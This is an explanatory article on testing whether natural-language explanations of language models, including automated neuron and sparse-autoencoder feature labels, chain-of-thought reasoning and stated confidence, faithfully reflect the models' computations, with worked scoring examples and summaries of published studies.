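# Do verbal explanations of language models track what the models compute? Neuron descriptions, chain-of-thought and stated confidence

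## What makes an explanation of a model faithful

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, from which it learns strategies that no programmer wrote. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that these strategies are inscrutable even to the people who built the system. Users, auditors and developers still want to know why a model gave a particular answer, and the most convenient explanation is a sentence or two of ordinary language. Sometimes a second model provides it by describing a component of the first, but often the model explains itself. These explanations tend to read well, but they may not be true of the network, and judging whether they are requires a rough understanding of what happens inside it.

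### Tokens, layers and neurons

The model first cuts its input into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current assistants, each layer has two main parts: an attention module, which moves information from one token position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts read the vector, compute something from it and add the result back in. The vector that every layer reads from and adds to in this way is the residual stream. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, a single layer does this (leaving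 out a rescaling step):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module adds its output. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the stream that leaves the last layer.

A neuron is one unit in a layer, usually inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce one number for each token, called the neuron's activation. "Activation" can also refer to a whole vector of such numbers, such as the residual stream.

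Researchers have better access to these numbers than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out. Working out what a recorded number means is harder. The same post describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. "Responds to citations" would correctly describe only some of that neuron's activity.

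Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model represents many more concepts than a layer has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every concept. The case for examining single coordinates is even weaker in the residual stream. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives some reason to treat individual neurons as units. The residual stream has no comparable operation, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) finds little reason to expect meaningful units to line up with the stream's coordinates.

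A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, one for each dictionary entry, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from them. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

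so that the rebuilt vector stays close to the original (the first term) while most coefficients stay at zero (the second, with $\lambda$ setting how much sparsity counts). Each direction in the dictionary is a feature. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with a single layer, and Anthropic's summary of the paper gives the scale: a layer of 512 neurons came apart into more than 4,000 features.

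Features usually respond to a narrower range of text than neurons do, but they are unlabelled, so a person or an automated method still has to describe each one. The training objective used to extract features also doesn't measure whether the model uses them, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

### Reasoning in writing

The other source of explanations is the model's own output. A chain-of-thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes this process as sampling from the model twice, first a reasoning trace $r$ given a question $x$, then an answer given both $x$ and $r$. In a post-hoc explanation, the model gives its answer first and its reasons after. Early CoTs came from prompting, for instance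 by asking a model to think step by step. A reasoning model is trained to write a long CoT before it answers, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

Sun notes that chain-of-thought was originally meant to improve performance. Its use as an explanation was a by-product. It might explain more than a post-hoc account can, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so the reasoning can affect the answer. But the input also includes the question, and the model may base its answer on that instead.

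### Convincing and accurate are different properties

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility that most later work starts from. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader. A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), makes explicit that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's answer is wrong.

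In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then a leading model, whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is coherent and its background facts are right. Anyone who took it as the model's reason would expect GPT-4 to also say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it answered no. The first answer therefore did not come from a general rule about pork in Morocco that the model applies whenever it is relevant.

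Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it, and anyone else can only report how good it sounds. They are thinking of cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of why. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may be worse for the judge to have it than to have none.

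### Describing the computation and predicting the behaviour

"Reflects the process" can set two different standards. The stricter one, which can be called internal faithfulness, requires the text to describe which information the network used and what it did with it. The weaker one, behavioural faithfulness, requires only that the text correctly predict what the model will do when the input changes.

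An explanation can fully meet the behavioural standard and still fail the internal one. For example, a program might multiply one-digit numbers by looking up the product in a stored table of a hundred entries, while someone explains that it adds the first number to itself as many times as the second number indicates. This explanation predicts every output but is wrong about how the program produces it. Corrupting the stored entry for 7 × 8 makes the program get that product wrong and no other, which would not happen if the program were adding.

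Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption, often unstated, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Barez and colleagues reject this assumption because two models with identical input–output behaviour can run very different computations, one using robust features of the problem and the other a brittle shortcut. If the models agree only on the inputs that researchers tested, the one using the shortcut may later fail in use.

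An explanation can also be faithful without helping people predict what a model will do. Chen and colleagues observe that a model's complete list of weights is a perfectly faithful account of it, but no human could predict anything from reading it. Verbal explanations may also be unable to match some of a model's internal computations, because a network can represent things for which people have no words, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously.

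An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because they would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though every highlight misrepresents which words mattered to the model.

### Deriving a prediction and checking it

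Tests of faithfulness are indirect because nobody can read a model's true reasoning and compare the explanation with it. A researcher instead predicts what should happen if the explanation is true, then checks the prediction. Sometimes the researcher can do this by running the model on more inputs. Otherwise, the researcher intervenes by changing an input, a reasoning step or an activation, and observes how the output changes.

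Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues built two tests on this pattern in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). In the first, an automatic editor searches for words that change the model's answer when inserted into the input. If the explanation for the new answer mentions none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful. One model had to decide whether a sentence about a man in a black suit supports the statement "A tall person in a suit", contradicts it or leaves it open. It answered that the sentence leaves it open, because not all men are tall. When the editor inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to contradiction and explained that a man is not a tall person, without mentioning the colour that had changed its answer.

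Their second test turns the model's stated reason into a new input. In one example, a model was asked whether a description of people talking outside a building implies that they are having a chat before going in. It answered that the description does not settle the matter, because people who are talking need not be having a chat. When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the same model answered that the first implies the second.

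Atanasova and colleagues combined the editor with random insertions and found unfaithful explanations on 37% to 59% of test items in the worst-scoring setup for each of three datasets. They stress that this is not an overall estimate of unfaithfulness. The count depends on how extensively the editor searches, and an inserted word can act indirectly by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence. The models were also small, versions of Google's T5-base fine-tuned for the study, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

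A deeper objection is that tests of this kind examine only the model's outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether those outputs are consistent with each other, which is less than the accepted definition of faithfulness requires. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) take up this argument in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* and propose a test based on activation patching, which intervenes on the computation itself. They run the model on the original input, then on a corrupted version with a few tokens replaced so that the answer changes. They then run the corrupted input again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token position with the activation from the original run. How far this restores the original output measures how much that activation contributed. They repeat the procedure across layers and positions to map what drove the answer,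 and make a second map of what drove the explanation. Their score is the similarity of the two maps.

This does use the model's internals, but it compares where the two texts come from without checking the explanation's content. A false explanation could come from the same activations as the answer and still score well.

A single clear failure on a test shows that an explanation is wrong about something, while a pass shows only that one prediction held. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and so must differ from it on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, on which tasks and for which kinds of input, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict.

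### Counterfactual simulatability

Chen and colleagues make the behavioural standard precise by defining counterfactual simulatability as how well an explanation lets an observer predict the model's behaviour on altered inputs. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The observer should then expect it to answer yes for penguins, and the researcher can test that prediction by asking the model.

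In the full procedure a language model writes a set of new questions that bear on the explanation (the counterfactuals). Human annotators read the original question, the answer and the explanation, and judge for each new question whether these entail an answer. Questions for which they entail nothing drop out. Precision is the share of the remaining questions, the set $C^*$, on which the annotators' inferred answer $h(x')$ matches the model's actual output $o_{x'}$:

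$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$. It is higher for explanations that have consequences for more varied questions, so "humans do not consume meat" scores higher than "Muslims do not consume pork". An explanation that merely restated the answer would have almost no generality.

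To check their method, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, on questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure does separate good explanations from bad ones. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their own answers to yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider low because guessing would score 50%. Chain-of-thought explanations were not substantially more precise than explanations written after the answer. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, and they conclude that training models to give explanations people approve of might not make those explanations more accurate. The annotators agreed only moderately on what an explanation entailed, so small differences in precision are weak evidence that one set of explanations is better than another.

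The design also has a gap, because an observer may predict the model's answer from general knowledge without using the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore compares the predictions that people and language models make without the explanation and with it. Any improvement measures the explanation's contribution.

### What each kind of text commits itself to

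The same logic applies to very different texts if they are specific enough to be wrong. A label is a short natural-language description of what a neuron or feature responds to or does. It implies which new passages should activate that unit, and a second model can predict this from the label alone. An activation verbalizer is a language model that receives another model's activation as input and describes it in text. Its description has to fit that activation, not just the passage the other model was processing. Reasoning text implies that the answer depends on the written steps, and that these steps include any cue that changes the answer, such as a hint planted in the prompt. Stated confidence is the model's report of its confidence in an answer, given as a percentage or a word like "probably". It is faithful if it matches the model's confidence as measured from its internals or by sampling,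 whereas calibration is tested by comparing stated confidence with the share of correct answers.

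## How neurons are labelled automatically

Large models have too many neurons for people to inspect one at a time, so researchers have another model write the labels. They give that model the inputs on which a neuron is most active, and it describes what those inputs have in common. There are also too many labels for people to read, so the scoring has to be automatic as well. Much of the work since 2023 has gone into reducing the compute that scoring takes or changing what the score measures.

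The approach started with images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built MILAN, a system that describes neurons in vision networks. For each neuron it takes the 15 images with the strongest activation and marks the regions where the neuron was active. Earlier tools could only pick from a fixed list of concepts, while MILAN writes its own phrase, such as "splashes of water". Hernandez and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 descriptions that online workers wrote for 20,000 neurons. From these it learned two probabilities: $p(d \mid E)$, that a person shown the image regions $E$ would write the description $d$, and $p(d)$, that a person would write $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN looks for the description that maximises

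$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.2, so a phrase that would suit almost any neuron loses to a more specific one. Hernandez and colleagues then measured how closely MILAN's descriptions resembled those that people wrote for the same neurons. This is nearer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness, because it can't catch a mistake that MILAN and the annotators share.

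### Explaining, simulating and scoring

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested labels by how well a model could predict a neuron's activations from them, instead of comparing them with human descriptions. They used GPT-4 to label the MLP neurons of the subject model, GPT-2 XL, which is much smaller and older. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes the label, and the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from the label alone.

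*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the explainer gets its data. The subject model processes 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, while the researchers record every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations. The explainer receives these as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment" as an example of such a description.

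The simulator then receives the label and some new excerpts, without the activations. For each token it assigns a probability to each of the numbers from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is their average, weighted by those probabilities:

$$s_t = \sum_{k=0}^{10} k \, p_t(k)$$

If the simulator gives the number 8 a probability of 60%, and 7 and 9 a probability of 20% each, the predicted activation for that token is 8.

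The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$, where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are their means:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

The score is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and close to 0 when the two are unrelated.

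This table compares two labels for a hypothetical neuron that responds to words about music, using an eight-token sentence. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "musical instruments" | Predicted from "words about music" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tuned | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cello | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| before | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
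| concert | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations have a mean of 2, and the predictions from "musical instruments" have a mean of 1. Subtracting the means and multiplying token by token gives a numerator of 56. The squared deviations add up to 74 for the real activations and 56 for the predictions, so

$$r = \frac{56}{\sqrt{74}\,\sqrt{56}} \approx 0.87$$

The same calculation gives 0.99 for "words about music", the better label. "Musical instruments" still scores 0.87 despite missing two of the three tokens on which the neuron was active, because the large value on "cello" dominates the sums. Correlation also ignores scale, so "musical instruments" would have scored exactly the same if the simulator had predicted 4 for "cello" instead of 8.

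In practice, a score pools the tokens of many excerpts and depends heavily on which excerpts are chosen. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which mix strongly activating excerpts with random ones (described in *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's 2024 course notes on the paper). The random excerpts penalise labels that are too broad. The label "nouns" might do reasonably well on text full of instruments, but it would lead the simulator to predict activity throughout an unrelated passage.

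Atkinson and Feucht also describe a more demanding score that Bills and colleagues regarded as the standard but mostly avoided because of its cost. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs, then measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move away from the original ones. For comparison, the researchers repeat this with the neuron fixed at its mean activation. The score is

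$$1 - \frac{\text{average change with simulated activations}}{\text{average change with the mean activation}}$$

so a label earns 1 if the simulated neuron leaves the output unchanged, and 0 if it does no better than the mean. Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this, and people who compared labels also tended to prefer the ones with higher correlation scores.

### Most of the first labels scored poorly

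Bills and colleagues published labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons, 6,400 in each of the model's 48 layers. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had a label that scored 0.8 or more. The mean score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to zero. Later layers scored lower than earlier ones, and scores fell sharply for larger subject models. OpenAI wrote in its summary that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Even the few high scores should be read with caution, because Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* and called their findings "inauspicious" even for the top 0.6%.

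Low scores seem to arise both because the explainer misses patterns and because no short label fits some neurons. OpenAI reported that human explanations were better than GPT-4's, and that scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. Lee and colleagues got better labels just by changing the prompt format. They argued that a list of tokens interleaved with numbers is hard to follow, so they showed the explainer ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.21 and the prompt shrank by more than half. With GPT-4 the format made no significant difference, so it probably matters less for stronger models.

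There is also evidence that the low scores were due to the neurons themselves. Bills and colleagues searched for easily explained directions in activation space by alternately labelling a direction and adjusting it to fit the label better. In layer 10, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of this gain is expected, because the search optimises the same score that is reported. But the result shows that the explainer could describe some directions well in a layer where it failed on most neurons.

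### Training the explainer and the simulator

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce (2024) kept the overall procedure but trained models specifically for it. They labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Neurons in this model can have strongly positive or negative activations, so the researchers gave each neuron two labels, one for each direction.

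The explainer sees 10 to 20 of the strongest excerpts, with the most active tokens highlighted, and writes many candidate labels. A simulator scores each candidate on 20 strongly activating excerpts and 5 random ones that the explainer has not seen, and the highest-scoring label goes into the database. This is best-of-$k$ sampling, where $k$ is the number of candidates. For one neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", the explainer wrote five candidates. The one that listed the fragments scored 0.86, while one about technical terminology scored 0.01 and one about mentions of stability scored 0.08. A single sample might easily have put one of the low-scoring labels in the database.

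Scoring 25 candidate labels for every neuron would be too slow with a model the size of GPT-4, so Choi and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the activations directly. They also trained the explainer on the highest-scoring labels from an earlier round of sampling, so it produced better labels from fewer candidates. Generating and scoring labels for the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

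Choi and colleagues then compared these labels with those of a human expert on 100 random neurons. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, whereas human labels had scored higher in OpenAI's study the year before. The expert could check scores and revise, but tried only about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the explainer. Choi and colleagues also repeated the comparison using a larger Llama model as the simulator, with prompting but no fine-tuning. The automatic labels still scored higher, but the two averages dropped to 0.38 and 0.34.

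The labels and neurons were the same, so the drop from 0.61 to 0.38 shows how much a simulation score depends on the simulator. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their fine-tuned simulator might have learned associations between wording and activations that a human reader would not understand, in which case it could favour labels that are less useful to people. The jump from 0.151 to 0.61 is therefore a poor measure of how much labels improved between the two projects, which also differed in subject model and text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) makes a more general claim in its title, that most of the variance in such scores comes from choices in the labelling pipeline.

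### From neurons to SAE features

By 2024 many researchers had switched from labelling neurons to labelling SAE features. The pipeline needs little change because a feature, like a neuron, has one activation per token. Bricken and colleagues had already used explanation and simulation on the features of their one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's production models, and checked whether the features merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of the features they examined, no neuron in any preceding layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature's activations.

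*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) found that labels for SAE features scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, even when it counted only the most active neurons on each token to make them as sparse as features tend to be. A higher label score doesn't prove that the model computes with these features, though. Choi and colleagues chose to keep using neurons, whose labels they found useful without having to train an SAE. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with SAE features, which weakens one of the main arguments for using SAE features instead.

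An SAE can have millions of features, so the cost of each label matters. Paulo and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built an open-source pipeline called Delphi that shows the explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. They estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost $200. Simulation would cost far more because it requires a prediction for every token.

They also thought that simulation tested the wrong thing, because it concentrates on text where a feature is active, and a typical SAE feature is inactive on more than 99.99% of text. EleutherAI gives the example of a simulator that marks the word "stop" wherever it appears. If the feature responds to "stop" only in some contexts, its label is too broad, but the correlation can still be high. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a classifier that should separate text that activates the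 feature from text that doesn't.

### Detection and fuzzing

In detection, a scoring model receives the label and a set of short passages, and predicts, yes or no, whether each passage as a whole activates the feature. Some passages activate it, at every level from barely active to the maximum, and the others are random. A label can score well by describing the kind of text in which the feature is active, even if it does not identify the exact token.

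In fuzzing, the scoring model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label scores well if it identifies the tokens that activate the neuron, which is close to what simulation measures.

The difference between the two scores can reveal what is wrong with a label. For example, a feature might be active on "in" only when a year follows, but be labelled "the word 'in'". This label would score well on fuzzing, because "in" is the activating token, and badly on detection, because many random passages also contain the word. This depends on the word being common. If the feature responded to "stop" in certain contexts, few random passages would contain "stop", and detection might miss the error too. Paulo and colleagues recommend using several scores together, and say that the choice of non-activating passages still needs work.

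They compared the methods on price and on agreement with human ratings of how well 81 labels described the activating text. The costs below assume 100 passages per feature and an open 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the scorer.

| Score | Task for the scoring model | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
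| Fuzzing | Decide whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the activation of every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The lower price for simulation requires access to the scoring model's token probabilities, which the companies behind leading closed models generally don't provide. The last column is based on only 81 labels, so fuzzing's advantage over simulation there is uncertain, but the cheaper methods don't appear to agree with people any less than simulation does.

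Testing across the whole range of activations also revealed a problem with showing the explainer only the strongest examples, as Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues had done. The resulting labels are concise and specific but often fail to describe weaker activations. Labels based on examples from the whole range cover more of the feature's behaviour, though some are too vague to mean much. Scoring labels only on the strongest excerpts would miss this trade-off.

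Both families of scores are still in use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) says simulation and Delphi dominate current practice, and puts the saving from Delphi's combination of detection and open models at about 150-fold. The explainers have changed more. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) follows Paulo and colleagues' recipe with a Gemini 3 model. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer using activations as feedback, on the grounds that explainers without such feedback often hallucinate or over-generalise. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) replaces free prose with labels in a structured language. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses no example texts and trains a model to turn a feature's direction directly into words.

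### Labels for what a feature does to the output

All of these labels describe the text that activates a unit but not what the unit does next, as OpenAI pointed out in 2023. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences, and the same label would fit both.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but no simple description fits the text that activates it. To score labels for such features, they amplified the feature while the model wrote and measured how much the resulting text raised the probability that a scoring model gave the label. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe.

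Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two cheap ways to write such labels. Their method VocabProj takes the feature's direction $v_f$ and multiplies it by the matrix $W_U$ that the model itself uses to turn the residual stream into a score for each possible next token:

$$w = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

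LayerNorm is a rescaling step. The highest values in $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most, and the lowest to those it suppresses most. An explainer writes the label from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens, without any example text. The other method, TokenChange, measures the feature's effect by intervention. It runs the model on 32 random prompts, first normally and then with the feature set to a high value, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

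Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the labels against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more strongly on average, which is a fairly lenient requirement. In the output test, the subject model continues a few open-ended prompts with the feature amplified, then does the same with each of two random features. A judge model reads the label and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

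Labels from activating text did better on the input test, while output-centric labels did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 86% of labels from activating text passed the input test, compared with 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. For features in Gemma-2 2B's residual stream, the judge picked the right texts for 49% of labels from activating text, 57% from VocabProj and 55% from TokenChange. None of these output scores is very high, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the test as fairly noisy. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence generally produced better results than giving it either alone.

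One of their examples shows why the combination helps. A feature was active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, and amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature seems to represent war as a figure of speech, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", and neither observation alone would lead a reader to that interpretation.

Output-centric labels can also help with "dead" features, which are never active on any text in the researchers' dataset and so have no examples to show an explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used VocabProj and TokenChange to suggest inputs, which activated 62% of the dead features they sampled from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B but only 9% of those from its MLP layers. The methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks something no particular word expresses, such as a token's position in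 the text.

A model that handles both images and text can be used to describe its own visual features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds such a model a blank image, amplifies one feature in the part that processes images, and asks what the image shows. The descriptions improved with larger language models, and improved further when the model also received the images that activate the feature most.

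## Whether neuron labels survive stricter tests

A simulation score tests a label on only a small sample of text, but a label such as "days of the week" implies that the neuron is active on all seven names and on nothing else. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested labels on this stricter reading, under which a label is wrong if the neuron is inactive on text that fits it or active on text that does not.

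They drew 300 neurons at random from the GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find text on which each neuron should be active, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label, and put each one in a sentence. To find activity outside the label, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and removed the rest.

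If $E$ is the set of test sentences that fit the label and $A$ the set that activate the neuron, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision is low when the neuron is often inactive on text that fits the label, and recall is low when it is often active on other text. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are.

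The labels' precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another, supposedly for four-digit years, responded to 1959 but not to 2003. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, but all 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation.

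A similar, hypothetical neuron shows how a label can score well in simulation and still fail this test. Suppose the neuron is strongly active on "Wednesday" and "Friday", weakly active on "deadline", and inactive on the other five days. Its strongest excerpts all contain one of the two days, so the explainer writes "days of the week". The simulator receives five strong excerpts and five random ones. Suppose the real activation is 9 on the day name in each strong excerpt and 0 on every other token, and the simulator predicts 8 on those day names and 0 elsewhere. The correlation is then exactly 1. The error can show up only if a random excerpt contains another day or the word "deadline". If 1 excerpt in 100 does, the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%.

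A stricter test might use 70 sentences that name a day, ten for each, and 30 that contain "deadline":

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence names a day | 20 | 50 |
| Sentence contains "deadline" | 30 | 0 |

The label has a perfect simulation score, but its precision is 20/70 (0.29) and its recall is 20/50 (0.40), so its F1 is 0.33.

In defence of the label, this test treats any activation above zero as activity, so "deadline" counts as much as "Wednesday" even if it barely activates the neuron. OpenAI also claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. That may be enough for getting a rough idea of what the neuron responds to, but not for using the neuron to detect every mention of a topic. Some labels are also too vague to test clearly. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues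 ask whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language.

### Swapping the activations of labelled neurons

Even perfect precision and recall would show only that a neuron's activation tracks a concept, not that the model uses that activation. Huang and colleagues therefore also tested labels by intervention. In their example, the model should complete the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. While the model processes this prompt, the researcher gives a neuron labeled "years" the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the model gets the year from this neuron, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, it does not need the year from this neuron in this task.

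Changing one neuron is unlikely to change an answer, so Huang and colleagues tested groups of neurons. They chose labels about numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together make up 27% of the full set of labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. The researchers ranked neurons by the score of the relevant label, swapped the activations of a given top percentage, and counted how often the output changed in the way expected from the label.

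On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as the same number of neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers had more effect, but still far less than neurons chosen, without using labels, by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words. GPT-4's labels therefore failed to identify useful neurons that the activity measurements found.

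The labelled neurons may still have some effect on the model. Huang and colleagues found no task in which a single neuron could change the model's behaviour in the predicted way, and even when they selected neurons by direct measurement, they needed hundreds. Part of the failure may come from treating neurons as the unit of explanation. Another possible cause is that GPT-4 wrote the labels from activating text, without any evidence about how the neurons affected the output. The experiments cover only one small model and labels from 2023, so they cannot settle how good current labels are.

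### What a high score can hide

Replacing neurons with SAE features did not remove the problem. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reviews several critiques of feature labels, including a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues of untrained transformers, which have random weights and have learned nothing about language. SAEs trained on the activations of these transformers received label scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the activations of a trained model. McCann also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which found that random baselines match trained SAEs on these scores.

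A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents something the model learned. The label may still be accurate. Even a random network turns the same word into related vectors each time, so an SAE could find a feature that is active only on "cello" and is correctly labeled that way. Researchers can control for this by also running the whole pipeline on a random model and reporting how far the trained model's scores exceed the random model's.

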